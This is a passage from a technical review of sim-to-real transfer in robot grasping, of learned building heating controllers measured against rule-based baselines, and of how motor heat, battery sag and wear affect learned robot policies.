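| Pinto and Gupta | One Baxter, using both arms | 700 hours | About 50,000 | 66% |
| Levine and colleagues | 6 to 14 arms | Two months | Over 800,000 | 80% |
| Kalashnikov and colleagues | 7 Kuka arms | Four months | 580,000, then 28,000 more | 87%, then 96% |

The success rates in the table come from different objects and setups, so they don't measure how much each increase in data helped. However, Kalashnikov and colleagues tested Levine's method on their own robots, and it succeeded 78% of the time after training on 900,000 attempts. That is more data than QT-Opt used, so the learning method mattered as well as the quantity of data.

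The QT-Opt paper gives two durations for its data collection, several weeks in one place and four months, or about 800 robot hours, in another. At 800 hours, each attempt would have taken about five seconds, which seems short for up to 20 separate movements.

Kalashnikov and colleagues still used simulation to compare designs, then repeated the best ones with real data. The policy did better in both simulation and reality when it received the gripper's status and height along with the image. On the real robot, these added inputs raised its success rate from 53% to 70% in a shortened training run. Their simulator was therefore a useful guide to design, unlike the one in which OpenAI's block-turning policies ranked in the wrong order.

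### Making simulated images look real

Google's researchers also tried to reduce the number of real grasping attempts. *Using Simulation and Domain Adaptation to Improve Efficiency of Deep Robotic Grasping* (Bousmalis, Irpan and colleagues, 2017) introduced GraspGAN, which trains two networks against each other. A generator alters simulated images to look like photographs, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish the altered images from real ones.

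A generator trained only to fool the discriminator might move an object or erase part of the gripper. The simulator's record of whether the grasp succeeded would then no longer match the picture. GraspGAN therefore trains the generator to minimise

λ₁ × realism loss + λ₂ × grasp-prediction loss + λ₃ × content loss

where the λs are weights. The content loss penalises large changes to the image. It also makes the generator label each pixel as background, tray, arm or object, which helps it keep everything in place.

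The researchers trained grasping networks on about 8 million simulated images and varying amounts of real data. They then tested each network with 612 attempts on six Kuka arms, using 36 objects that were not in the training data. In simulation, the robots had succeeded in 70–90% of attempts. The real results were:

| Training | No real success labels | 94,000 labelled real images | 188,000 | 9.4 million |
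|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | – | 31% | 35% | 68% |
| Unaltered simulated images, plus any real ones | 24% | 40% | 58% | 74% |
| GraspGAN, plus any real images | 63% | 60% | 69% | 77% |

The 9.4 million images came from about a million real attempts, so 188,000 images represent roughly 20,000 attempts. With GraspGAN and simulated data, those 20,000 attempts gave about the same success rate as the full million did alone, so simulation replaced about 98% of the real attempts for this system. The mixed GraspGAN runs also used a second technique, which discouraged the grasping network from distinguishing simulated images from real ones, so the result can't be attributed to the generator alone.

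GraspGAN reached the 63% in the first column without labels showing which real grasps had succeeded, but leaving them out saved almost no robot time. Its generator had trained on all 9 million or so real images, which came from about a million grasp attempts, and the robots had recorded the outcomes of those attempts automatically. When the generator had only 94,000 real images, the success rate was 60%, even though the grasping network then had the labels too.

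### Turning both kinds of image into a common form

*Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim* (James, Wohlhart and colleagues, 2018) introduced RCAN, a method that avoids the need for real images. The simulator draws every scene twice, once with random textures and lighting, and once in a "canonical" version with a fixed light and plain colours for the tray, arm and background. A generator learns to convert the random version into the canonical one. It can also convert photographs, which it handles as further variations of the scene.

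Because the simulator provides matching pairs, the generator can train on direct comparisons:

loss = λₓ × image error + λₘ × pixel-label error + λ_d × depth error

A discriminator also helps to keep the output sharp. The grasping policy, trained with QT-Opt, receives both the original image and the converted one.

All the simulation-trained policies succeeded in 98–99% of simulated attempts. On real arms, with 102 attempts per robot on objects they hadn't seen before, the results were very different:

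| Initial training | No further real attempts | 5,000 further attempts | 28,000 further attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580,000 real attempts | 87% | 85% | 96% |
| Plain simulation | 21% | 30% | not reported |
| Simulation, mild randomization | 37% | 85% | not reported |
| Simulation, heavy randomization | 33% | 85% | 92% |
| RCAN | 70% | 91% | 94% |

RCAN was clearly the best choice for a team with no real data. With 5,000 real attempts, which took about a day to collect, it slightly outperformed the policy trained on 580,000 real attempts. With 28,000, it came within two points of the best real-data result. The initial 580,000 attempts had therefore improved that result only slightly, if at all, since the difference could be chance. At 28,000 attempts, ordinary heavy randomization was only two points behind RCAN, so converting the images no longer made much difference.

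Success rates before training on real attempts were also a poor guide to what each policy had learned. The policies from plain and mildly randomized simulation were 16 points apart at first, but 55 points apart after 5,000 real attempts. James and colleagues suggest that random textures force a network to learn general visual features, which it can then adapt quickly to a real camera. An engineer who judged randomization only by its initial 33–37% success rate might have abandoned it before seeing this larger benefit.

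James and colleagues had an advantage because Kalashnikov's group had already tested QT-Opt's design on the 580,000 real attempts. Those attempts aren't included in the table as data used by RCAN. A team without access to that work might have needed more than 5,000 attempts to do as well.

### Dex-Net and depth images

While Google was collecting real grasps, a group at Berkeley trained a successful grasping system on synthetic data alone. *Dex-Net 2.0* (Mahler, Liang and colleagues, 2017) used depth images instead of colour ones. The group generated 6.7 million examples from 1,500 3D object models.

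Instead of simulating each lift, they calculated whether the grasp should hold. The calculation varied the friction and the positions of the object and gripper, then averaged the quality of the grasp over those variations. If this average was high enough and the gripper wouldn't hit anything, the grasp counted as a success. From these examples, a network learned to estimate

Q(u, y) = E[ S | u, y ]

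Here u is a possible grasp, y is the depth image, and S is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The robot scores several hundred possible grasps and uses the best one. Because the labels favour grasps that hold over a range of friction values, a moderate error in the assumed friction should matter less.

On an ABB YuMi, a two-armed industrial robot, the system succeeded in 93% of 80 attempts with eight awkwardly shaped objects whose models it had trained on. On ten household objects it had never seen, it succeeded in 80% of 50 attempts. With a better search for high-scoring grasps, it succeeded in 94% of 100 attempts on a different set of 40 new household objects. A version trained on only 400 real attempts succeeded 68% of the time on the same ten household objects. This shows that synthetic data is a good choice for a small laboratory, but not that a synthetic example is worth as much as a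 real one, since the system trained on nearly 17,000 times as many synthetic examples.

Depth is easier to simulate than colour because it depends on fewer things. For a matt surface, the brightness of a pixel is roughly

brightness = reflectivity × light × cos(angle between surface and light)

A tray with reflectivity 0.8 under a light of strength 100 looks as bright as a tray with reflectivity 0.4 under a light of strength 200. To reproduce the pixel, a simulator has to model both the material and the lighting correctly. A perfect depth reading would be the same for both trays, because it depends only on the shape of the scene and the position of the camera. Bousmalis and colleagues likewise note that simulated colour images usually differ from real ones much more than simulated depth images do.

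Real depth cameras make errors, and some of Dex-Net's grasps failed because the camera missed thin parts of an object, so the gripper appeared to have room where it didn't. The Berkeley team added noise to its training images to prepare the network for these errors. On the eight known objects, success rates were 78% with part of this noise removed, 83% with the usual amount and 86% with double that amount. With 80 attempts each, these differences are too small to show that the noise helped.

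Dex-Net's task was also easier. The robot usually faced one object at a time on a flat table, and each object weighed less than 250 g and stood more than 1 cm high. Google's robots had to pick from cluttered bins, and the GraspGAN tests included transparent bottles and deformable objects. So we can't tell from Dex-Net's 94% and GraspGAN's 63% how much of the difference is due to depth images. To measure that, someone would have to train colour and depth versions of the same system and test them on the same bins.

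### Was rendering really the obstacle?

The RCAN results are the best evidence for the usual explanation. The success rate of the policy trained in plain simulation fell 78 points, from 99% in the simulator to 21% on the robot. With RCAN, which used the same physics engine and learning method, it fell only 29 points, so changing how the policy handled images removed more than half of the loss. RCAN helped by giving the policy images that looked similar in simulation and on the robot. These flat-coloured canonical images are no more realistic than ordinary simulated ones, so "unrealistic rendering" is a slightly misleading name for the problem.

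Images also accounted for some of the remaining 29 points. The policy trained in simulation had learned to detect an empty gripper and try again, but it rarely did this on the real robot. James and colleagues think that small errors in the converted images looked like objects between the fingers. After 5,000 real attempts, the robot began retrying, and they believe that also giving the policy the original camera image helped. Retries and better handling of real contact may each explain part of the rise from 70% to 91%, but the paper doesn't separate their effects.

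There is little direct evidence about contact physics. Bousmalis and colleagues varied the mass and friction of simulated objects, but their results don't really support their conclusion that this kind of variation is important. With randomly generated shapes, success rose from 71.9% to 74.0%, and with realistic models it fell from 69.6% to 68.6%. Both changes are small enough to be chance. These networks had also trained on about 940,000 real images, which may have corrected errors in the simulated contacts.

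Contact physics more plausibly mattered for soft objects. Levine's robots learned to pick up a sponge by pressing one finger into the middle, whereas they gripped hard objects from both sides. A simulator that treats everything as rigid can't teach the sponge grasp. But a sponge also looks different from a block, so a robot that fails to pick one up could be misreading the image or misjudging the contact. Zhang's method would help distinguish these causes. An engineer could track the objects in a real bin, redraw the scene as a simulated image, and let the policy control the real arm from that image. The images would then match the training ones, so most of the remaining failures would come from contact or movement. The grasping studies described here don't report such a test.

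A shortage of simulated object shapes does not explain the move to real-robot data well. GraspGAN's developers had 51,300 realistic models available for simulation, while the real robots trained on about 1,100 objects. Networks trained with 1,000 random shapes, made by sticking blocks together, also did slightly better on real objects than networks trained with the realistic models, under all four kinds of randomization.

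Access to robots probably influenced who chose real data. Pinto and Gupta's Baxter made about 72 attempts an hour. At that rate, working nine hours a day, it would have needed almost two and a half years to make 580,000 attempts. Running seven or fourteen arms unattended makes the approach practical, and it removes the need to build a convincing simulator. Mahler and colleagues cited the months of robot time as a reason to use synthetic data. Apart from Pinto and Gupta's study, the large real-data experiments described here all came from Google and its sister company X. The move to real data was therefore partly those companies' choice, and their researchers soon showed, with GraspGAN and RCAN, how to move much of the training back to simulation.

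### Mixing simulated and real data

Even data from a fleet of robots reflects the conditions in which it was collected. Levine and colleagues expected their system to do poorly on robots that differed much from their own, and on shelves, because every training grasp had been on a flat surface. A new task may require another round of data collection. Simulated scenes are easier to change, which is one reason to combine simulated and real data.

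Simulated data can help even when real data is plentiful. In the GraspGAN study, adding unaltered simulated images to all 9.4 million real ones raised the success rate from 68% to 74%. With 612 attempts per network, a difference this large would be unusual by chance. This gain came from the simplest form of mixing, in which half of each training batch is simulated.

Manipulation research in 2026 still relies on this combination, but the amount of real data can be small. The visual-tactile peg-insertion policy had 20 real demonstrations for each familiar object, compared with RCAN's 5,000 grasps. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because each demonstration shows a complete solution, whereas more than nine in ten of Pinto and Gupta's random attempts failed. Demonstrations often come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the whole task, so a collection of them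 can't grow overnight as Google's grasping data did.

Simulated images also still differ from real ones, and making them more realistic won't correct a scene whose objects have the wrong weights and sizes, like the one in *SO-101 Bench*.

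## Building controllers against rule-based baselines

A heating controller can be tested in only one winter a year, whereas a grasping robot can make thousands of attempts, each with a result within seconds. A low energy bill doesn't prove that the heating controller saved energy, because the winter may have been mild. To claim a saving, researchers need a baseline, which is an estimate of how much energy the building's previous controller would have used in the same weather. That controller is usually rule-based, meaning it follows fixed schedules and thresholds, such as heating to 20 °C in winter and cooling to 24 °C in summer.

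### Heat storage, weather and thermostats

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested two controllers in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. They describe the house with one equation:

C × dT/dt = (T_mass − T)/R_mass + (T_out − T)/R_out + heating + other gains

Here T is the indoor air temperature, T_out is the outdoor temperature, and T_mass is the temperature of the heavy parts of the building, such as walls and floors. C is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree. R_mass and R_out measure how strongly the house resists the flow of heat along each path. The other heat gains come from sunshine, people and appliances, which the controller can't adjust.

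For this house, the researchers estimated C at 6.5 kWh per degree, R_mass at 1.06 degrees per kilowatt and R_out at 2.04. With these values, the indoor temperature takes about 4.5 hours to complete 63% of its response to a change in heating, so a controller has to start warming the house well before anyone gets up. Underfloor heating is even slower, because the water has to warm the floor first, and the floor keeps releasing heat after the valves close.

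When the team fitted the same equation to data from another winter, R_mass barely changed, but R_out fell to 1.07 and T_mass rose from 20.6 to 26.25 °C. The paper calls the two sets of values similar, but the second implies a response time of only 2.6 hours. The second set describes a leakier house with a hotter store of heat, and these two differences partly cancel. The thermostat settings had hardly varied that winter, so the data contained little information about how quickly the house warmed and cooled.

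A learned controller also rarely drives the heating equipment directly. According to *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024), most office buildings contain devices with their own control loops, and technicians program fixed operating conditions to make devices from different vendors work together. In the Indiana house, the controllers could only send a target temperature to the thermostat, in half-degree steps. The heat pump's own software set the compressor and fan speeds.

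### Estimating what the rules would have used

Some teams run the learned controller in the real building and the rules in a simulation of it. Any error in the simulation then affects the reported saving. If the simulator overestimates the rules' energy use by 10%, a controller that saves nothing will appear to save about 9%.

A simulator could predict temperatures accurately and still miscalculate energy use, for example by assuming the boiler is more efficient than it is. Goldfeder's group checks its simulator with a replay test that averages the temperature errors, so the test could miss this kind of mistake.

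A measured baseline avoids the problem, but the rules and the new controller then have to run on different days. Weather normalisation adjusts for the difference. Mulayim and colleagues fitted a line to each controller's daily electricity use:

energy per day = b × (9.78 °C − average outdoor temperature)

Heating falls to zero at 9.78 °C, and b is the extra electricity used for each degree below that. Because all the lines meet zero at the same temperature, the saving is the same in any weather:

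saving = 1 − b_new / b_old

The researchers tested two controllers, each for about a month, against a baseline of the heat pump running at a constant thermostat setting. The first, a model predictive controller, used a model of the house to plan the next 24 hours, carried out the first hour of the plan and then planned again. The second, Ibex-RL, used reinforcement learning. It learned from a month of the house's records rather than in a simulator, and kept adjusting itself during the trial. The trial therefore doesn't test transfer from simulation, but it is a useful example of how to measure a saving. After excluding days with faults or less than 20 hours of operation, the researchers had 65 baseline days and 23 days for each new controller.

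| Controller | b (kWh per °C) | Saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature (95% interval) | Saving, adjusted for indoor–outdoor difference (95% interval) | Average indoor temperature | People predicted to be dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant setting | 5.25 | – | – | 19.9 °C | 7.3% |
| Predictive | 4.29 | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 19.1 °C | 9.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.14 | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) | 18.3 °C | 13.5% |

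The last column is a standard estimate of comfort, and practitioners usually accept values up to 10%. The trial doesn't show which of the new controllers saved more, since the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

The first savings column includes savings from letting the house get colder. The second adjusts for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, so it measures only how efficiently the equipment ran. With this adjustment, the saving from reinforcement learning drops from 20.9% to 8.0%. The baseline line in the second analysis also shows that each additional degree indoors adds about 5.1 kWh a day, so on a day averaging 0 °C outside, turning the old thermostat down by 1.6 degrees would have cut electricity use by about 16%.

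The occupants reported discomfort from the cold three times while the reinforcement learning controller was running. The first report came on the controller's second day, after the temperature had dropped. The other two came when the house was at 18 °C, the occupants' own setting for that time, so meeting the setting didn't guarantee comfort.

The adjustment doesn't account for sunshine or wind, and the reinforcement learning trial took place two winters after the baseline. The paper also doesn't explain why the intervals in the second savings column are much narrower than those in the first, even though the two sets of lines fit the data about equally well.

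Another problem with short trials is that a controller can use heat already stored in the building. If this house ends a trial 1.6 degrees cooler than it began, it has lost about 10 kWh of heat, which a heat pump might need 4 kWh of electricity to replace. That hardly matters over a month, but over three days at 50 kWh a day it would look like a saving of nearly 3%.

### How a weak baseline creates savings

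The percentage saving reported for a learned controller depends as much on the baseline's rules as on the controller itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro et al., 2026) cites a simulation study in which a learned controller used 3.2–6.3% less energy than a simple on–off controller and up to 10.5% less than another conventional controller, which varied the water temperature.

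The Indiana baseline was slightly wasteful too. It kept the house at 19.9 °C on average, while the occupants' preferred schedule, which was cooler at night, averaged 19.5 °C. An ordinary programmable thermostat following that schedule would have saved about 4% on a day averaging 0 °C, before counting any extra heating needed in the morning.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned controller with a much weaker rule-based baseline in a simulation of eight small houses in Morocco. The learned controller cut annual energy use by 27.6%, from 8,330 to 6,034 kWh. But under the rules, at least one house was outside the comfort range of 20–26 °C for 46.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% under the learned controller.

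The design of the rules helps to explain this. When people were present, the rules raised the heating setting only after a house fell below 19.5 °C and lowered the cooling setting only after it rose above 26.5 °C, so they didn't react until the temperature was half a degree outside the range. The paper describes the comparison as fair because every controller had the same inputs and limits, but rules with the same inputs can still be badly designed. Fixed heating and cooling settings of 21 and 25 °C would be an easy alternative to test. A second learned controller reduced the time outside the range to 15.4% but saved only 2.4% of the energy, so most of the first controller's saving disappeared when comfort improved.

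Better rules can also save a lot of energy without any learning. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, describe a rule that adjusts the indoor target to recent weather:

target temperature = 0.31 × average outdoor temperature + 17.8

When the outdoor average is 25 °C, this rule gives a target of about 25.6 °C instead of the usual 24 °C, so the building needs less cooling. The review cites savings of 30–50% from thermostats that apply this kind of rule and respond to whether people are present. A learned controller that saves 20% over a fixed setting might therefore save less than one of these thermostats.

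The comparison also has to hold comfort constant. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) tested three algorithms, one predictive and two based on reinforcement learning, on a simulated house in Brussels. It either treated the comfort limits as strict or added to the energy cost a penalty for breaking them. With the largest penalty in the main comparison, the three algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy use, while switching between the penalty and strict limits changed energy use by 7–33%. A paper can therefore report a large saving that has little to do with learning if it gives its learned controller looser comfort limits than the rule-based baseline.

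### Heat from the next room

Many teams test a controller in a few rooms of a large building and report the savings for those rooms only. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) shows why these figures can be badly misleading.

Suppose a controller lowers the temperature of one room by a degree while the rest of the building stays the same. The room then loses less heat to the outdoors and to its neighbours. Let α_out be the heat that flows between the room and the outdoors for each degree of difference, and α_in the same for the neighbouring rooms. The changes in heating are:

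- in the controlled room, a fall of α_out + α_in
- in the neighbouring rooms, a rise of α_in
- in the whole building, a fall of α_out

The neighbours' heaters make up the heat that now flows into the cooler room. If the price of heat is steady and the same throughout the building, the overestimate as a share of the true saving is

α_in / α_out

An ordinary office has one outside wall and three inside walls. If all four walls are the same size and equally well insulated, and no heat passes through the floor or ceiling, the reported saving is four times the true one. For a room with no outside walls, the true saving is zero.

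Khabbazi and Kircher simulated five cold days in a building where the new controller ran the heating in a quarter of the floor area. The cost of heating that part fell from $10.17 to $8.34, or 18%. The cost of heating the rest rose by $1.21, so the total cost for the building fell by only $0.62, or 1.5%.

Researchers knew about this problem by the early 1990s, and one group dealt with it in 2002 by extending its control system to the whole building. Later studies mostly ignored it. In an earlier review of 80 field papers on commercial buildings, 46 covered controllers that ran only part of a building, and none of those explicitly accounted for heat from adjacent rooms when reporting savings. The 46 results may not all be badly wrong, because the error depends on the walls and on how far the controller changed the temperature. A report on one room can also make a new controller look worse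 than it was if the controller kept that room warmer than the rules did, because some of the heat went to the neighbouring rooms.

The paper proposes calculating the saving from room temperatures and the heat flow through the walls, without estimating the baseline energy. This assumes that both controllers use the same amount of energy for each unit of heat, so it would miss savings from running the equipment more efficiently, like the 8–11% in the Indiana house. The heat flow between rooms is also hard to measure accurately, and the method doesn't apply to reductions in peak demand.

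### Simulation-trained controllers in real buildings

Mulayim and colleagues list four earlier trials of reinforcement learning in homes or residential test units:

| Trial | Test days | Training | Baseline | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven, 2016 | 3 | In the real building | Measured | Cooling better matched to solar power |
| Knoxville, 2020 | 5 | Simulator | Simulated | 11–21% lower cost |
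| Dübendorf, 2022 | 5 | Simulator | Measured | 27% less energy |
| Dübendorf, 2025 | 30 | Simulator | Measured | 26–32% less energy, similar comfort |

Researchers reported savings for all three simulation-trained controllers. The longer Dübendorf trial is the best evidence, because it had a measured baseline and lasted a month. The Knoxville result depends on the accuracy of the simulated baseline, and the test lasted only five days. Even with 23 days of data, the interval for savings from reinforcement learning in Indiana ran from 2.6% to 38.3%.

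Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues tested a simulation-trained controller in an occupied three-storey house in Madrid. They trained it for 200 simulated heating seasons in a digital twin (a simulated copy of the house). Every half hour, it set the temperature of the water from the heat pump and opened or closed the valve for each part of the underfloor heating. The interval was long enough to avoid switching the heat pump on and off too often. The controller then ran the real house from 24 March to 5 April 2026 without further training.

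Temperatures mostly stayed within the occupants' chosen ranges, and the violations were less than 1 °C. But rooms often approached or exceeded their upper limits. Manjavacas and colleagues attribute this mainly to sunshine, because the valves were fully closed while the rooms got warmer or cooled only slowly. They say the digital twin had difficulty reproducing the effects of sunshine.

The controller may have contributed to the overheating even though the valves were closed. It may have stored too much heat in the floor before the sun came out, and a warm floor keeps heating the room after the valves close. The researchers could test their explanation by replaying the recorded valve positions, water temperatures and weather in the digital twin. If the simulated rooms stayed cooler than the real ones only when the sun was shining, that would support it.

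Even a perfect digital twin might not have prevented the overheating. In the team's earlier simulations of another house, comfort violations were also largest at the beginning and end of the heating season, when sunshine had more influence. No heating controller can cool a room that the sun has overheated, so a rule-based controller might have done no better. In the digital twin, the main problem had been that one bedroom's temperature fell up to 2 °C below its lower limit in the coldest months, which a spring trial couldn't test.

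Comfortable temperatures also don't show that a controller saved energy. When the researchers worsened the insulation and other properties of the first simulated house, average comfort violations stayed near 0.1 °C in most cases, but energy use rose every time. A controller that measures room temperature can make up for errors in its training model by supplying more heat. A leakier house needs more heat under any controller, so finding out whether the learned controller was wasteful would require comparing it with a rule-based one in the same house.

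Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report that a controller tested by Silvestri and colleagues used 29% more energy than an ideal predictive controller in simulation. In the real building, it controlled the temperature 68% better than the best rules. The two results are compatible because the ideal controller is a much harder standard than ordinary rules. The first result also measures energy use while the second measures temperature control, and better temperature control doesn't by itself mean lower energy use.

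None of the trials described here found that a simulation-trained controller used more energy, cost more to run or gave worse comfort than the rules it replaced. There are too few trials to show how rare such losses are. The nearest case is the Indiana house, where the learned controller gave worse comfort than the constant setting, but that controller hadn't trained in a simulator.

### Losing to the rules in simulation

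Learned controllers can perform worse than good rule-based ones even without a reality gap. In *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*, Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024) trained three algorithms to control simulations of a five-zone office and a data centre, each in three climates. They scored every controller on a combination of energy use and comfort.

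In the office, none of the three algorithms beat the rules in any climate. The rules used one pair of heating and cooling settings from June to September and another for the rest of the year. The comfort range changed on the same dates. The best learned controller had trouble adapting to this sudden change, which anyone who knows the dates can write into a rule in one line.

In the data centre, one algorithm scored better than the rule-based controller in all three climates and used less power, but it let the temperature leave the permitted range more often. That range protects the computers, so an operator might reasonably prefer the rule-based controller.

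The controllers trained and ran in the same simulator, so errors in its physics can't explain these results. The likely causes are the training, the scoring and how well the rules suited the task. If a controller like this also lost to the rules in a real building, that alone wouldn't show that transfer had failed. Engineers would first need to compare both controllers in the simulator.

### Thermostats, lost messages and setup costs

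In Indiana, the controllers planned how much power the heating should use but could only send the thermostat a temperature. The thermostat measured temperature in a different place from the controllers' sensor and often stopped the heating early. The house therefore used less energy than the reinforcement learning controller had planned, and part of that controller's saving may have been accidental.

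The mismatch also affected what the controller learned, because it updated its model of the house using actions that the equipment hadn't carried out as planned. By the end of the month, its estimate of the sun's effect had become negative, as if sunshine cooled the house. Mulayim and colleagues suggest two reasons, the mismatched actions and a lack of variety in the data, but didn't test them separately. A simulation-trained controller would face the same mismatch if its simulator let it set the heating power directly. Adding the thermostat's logic to the simulator would be a sensible remedy.

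Failures in outside software or the measurement system interrupted the reinforcement learning controller five times, for about seven days in total. The researchers left affected days out of the energy comparison. Excluding them is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a homeowner's energy bill would include them. If the house had saved nothing on those seven days, the average saving over 30 days would have been about 16% instead of 20.9%.

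A lost message does more harm to a controller that is still learning than to a fixed one, where the thermostat only misses one command. A learning controller may record the command as carried out and then draw the wrong conclusion from how the house responded. The team therefore recommends reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the data.

Communication errors matter in larger buildings too. Mulayim and colleagues describe a comparison in a commercial testbed where controller failures often came from communication errors rather than from the algorithms. The predictive controller saved over 50% of the energy and reinforcement learning saved 48%. Savings that large are a reason to check how good the baseline was.

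The Indiana team first chose Gnu-RL, but it proved unworkable in the house, and a doctoral student spent about 45 days reworking it into Ibex-RL. The researchers estimate that installing the finished version in another house would take six days of engineering, compared with nine for the predictive controller. Each day could cost more than $1,000, which they equate to several years of energy savings in a typical home. At that price, the savings would probably take more than a decade to cover six days of work, even if the controller used less energy than the old thermostat from the start.

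## Wear, heat and conditions outside the training range

A controller can work well for weeks and then start to fail without any change to its software. Either the hardware has changed, or the same hardware is operating in conditions that training didn't cover. If a walking robot begins to slip, for example, the rubber on its feet may have worn smooth, or someone may have polished the floor. New rubber would fix the problem if the feet are worn, but if the floor was polished, the policy may need training with lower friction.

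### Drifts and breaks in the logs

Wear usually appears in the logs as a slow drift. A joint needs slightly more current each day for the same movement, or stops slightly further from its target. A new situation usually causes a sudden change that coincides with an identifiable event, such as a heavier load or a move to another room.

These patterns do not always hold. Replacing a part changes the hardware at once, which is probably why OpenAI's block-turning policy did much worse after a year of changes to the hand. But weather changes gradually, so a heating controller can drift into conditions it never trained on.

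A better test is to replay the same commands on the same floor every morning, with the battery charged and the motors cool. If the robot's response has changed, the plant has changed. If the response is the same but the policy now fails at its task, the policy has more likely met a situation outside its training range.

The same reasoning applies to buildings. Dirt on a heat exchanger gradually reduces the heat delivered at a given water flow and temperature, while recalibrating a thermometer can shift all its readings at once. A change in a fitted model is weaker evidence because it may only reflect uninformative data, as it probably did in the Indiana house.

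### Motors that overheat

Heat changes a robot within minutes, and most motors report their temperature, so it is much easier to measure than wear. The heat a motor produces is approximately

heat = k × torque² × (1 + α(T − 25))

where T is the motor's temperature in °C and α, about 0.0039, is the fractional rise in copper's resistance per degree. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, measured k at 0.49 watts per squared newton metre for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. A hip motor holding 10 Nm therefore gives off about 49 watts at 25 °C and 61 watts at 85 °C. The robot shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C.

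Training episodes are too short to reveal overheating. An extra 10 watts warms a motor by half a degree in 20 seconds, but eventually by about 20 degrees. A policy can therefore learn a gait that works for a minute but overheats the robot within an hour.

Ségas and colleagues trained a policy without any thermal model and had the robot carry 5 kg at 1 metre per second. The robot walked in a crouch and shut down after 19 minutes. They then fitted a thermal model to the robot and used it to train a new policy. The model uses about a second of torques and joint speeds to predict the temperature each motor would eventually reach, and the reward penalises the highest of these temperatures. With the new policy, the robot walked with straighter legs and drew 142 watts instead of 244. It ran for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty, even though the room was slightly warmer.

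The researchers logged all twelve motor temperatures, so heat is a well-established cause of the shutdown. It is less clear whether the robot needed such an elaborate reward. In simulation with the same load, a stronger penalty on squared torque lowered the hottest motor's predicted final temperature from 131 to 80 °C, which is below the shutdown threshold. The new reward lowered it to 72 °C. The endurance tests on the robot didn't include the policy trained with the stronger torque penalty.

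Conventional controllers overheat robots too. A Go2 running its factory controller shut down after about two hours without a load in a 27 °C room. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026) reports that heat built up in the hips of a wheeled version under both the manufacturer's controller and the team's own rough-terrain policy. As the robot rolled, its legs gradually spread outward, which apparently increased the load on the hips. The team trained another policy to lift the robot's feet periodically, and the robot completed a 2.8 km outdoor route without an overheating stop.

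Better cooling is another remedy. Ségas and colleagues note that the humanoid that beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 had liquid-cooled leg motors, though liquid cooling adds weight and uses power.

### Falling battery voltage

A battery's voltage falls as it discharges, and dips further whenever the motors draw a large current. Sánchez Roncero, Andersson and Ögren (2026), in *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight*, measured the effect on a 38 g drone. Its rotors settle at a speed proportional to

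(u × V)^0.8

where V is the voltage and u is the motor command, from 0 to 1. When V falls from 4.2 to 3.7 volts, the rotors' top speed drops by about 10%. Thrust grows roughly with the square of speed, so the maximum thrust drops by about 18%. The drone's firmware raises u to compensate, which means the loss matters mainly when u is near its limit.

The researchers trained two otherwise similar policies, one of which received the battery voltage as an input. Flying in a circle at 3.36 metres per second, both had an average error of about 4 cm. At 3.84 metres per second, the voltage input reduced the error from 8.5 to 7.2 cm. It also cut the average time for a 20-lap race from 99.8 to 95.2 seconds.

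Every policy trained with a battery model, so these results measure the benefit of knowing the voltage, not the harm of leaving the battery out of the simulator. Laps in the 20-lap races were no slower on average than laps in four-lap races, so discharge over about 100 seconds seems to have had little effect on these policies' performance.

In *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026), a humanoid drew so much current during an upward jump that its supply voltage briefly fell too low for it to keep operating, a failure known as a brownout. The researchers added a battery model to the simulator and penalised voltage dips in the reward. The robot had no further brownouts in their hardware trials.

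### Robot hands that degrade during experiments

The evidence for mechanical wear is much less precise. In the *DeXtreme* experiments, ribbon cables in the four-fingered hand sometimes broke or burned, disabling the joints they served. The researchers replaced cables, tightened screws and rested the hand for a few hours after every 10 to 15 trials.

One team ran most of its trials on a robot hand whose thumb was worn out and had a loose wire, and was surprised by how well the policies did. The team doesn't know whether a thumb in good condition would have done better, and says it has no rigorous experiments on these hardware problems. Alternating trials between the worn thumb and a new one would have measured the effect.

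The same study repeated its tests on different days. The best policy averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 consecutive successes in three sets of ten trials. The 90% margin on the highest average was ±19 successes, so these differences could easily be chance. The study also doesn't date the scores, so readers can't tell from them whether performance declined as the hand aged.

### Moving one condition past its limit

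Researchers can study new conditions separately from wear by keeping the robot the same and pushing one condition beyond its training range. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) did this in *RMA* by varying the load on a Unitree A1, a 12 kg robot. Their policy had trained with loads of up to 6 kg, but on the physical robot it carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate in five trials per load. Under the manufacturer's controller, the robot began to sag at 8 kg. Performance therefore doesn't necessarily collapse at the edge of the training range, though five trials per load are too few to locate the point where it starts to fall.

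The policy had never trained on stairs, but it succeeded in 80% of attempts to step down 15 cm and 70% of attempts to descend stairs on a hiking trail. If the 80% means four successes in five trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 96%.

The robot also crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs, with plastic wrapped around its feet. This surface may have been within the training range, because the simulated friction coefficient went down to 0.05 and oiled plastic may be no more slippery than that.

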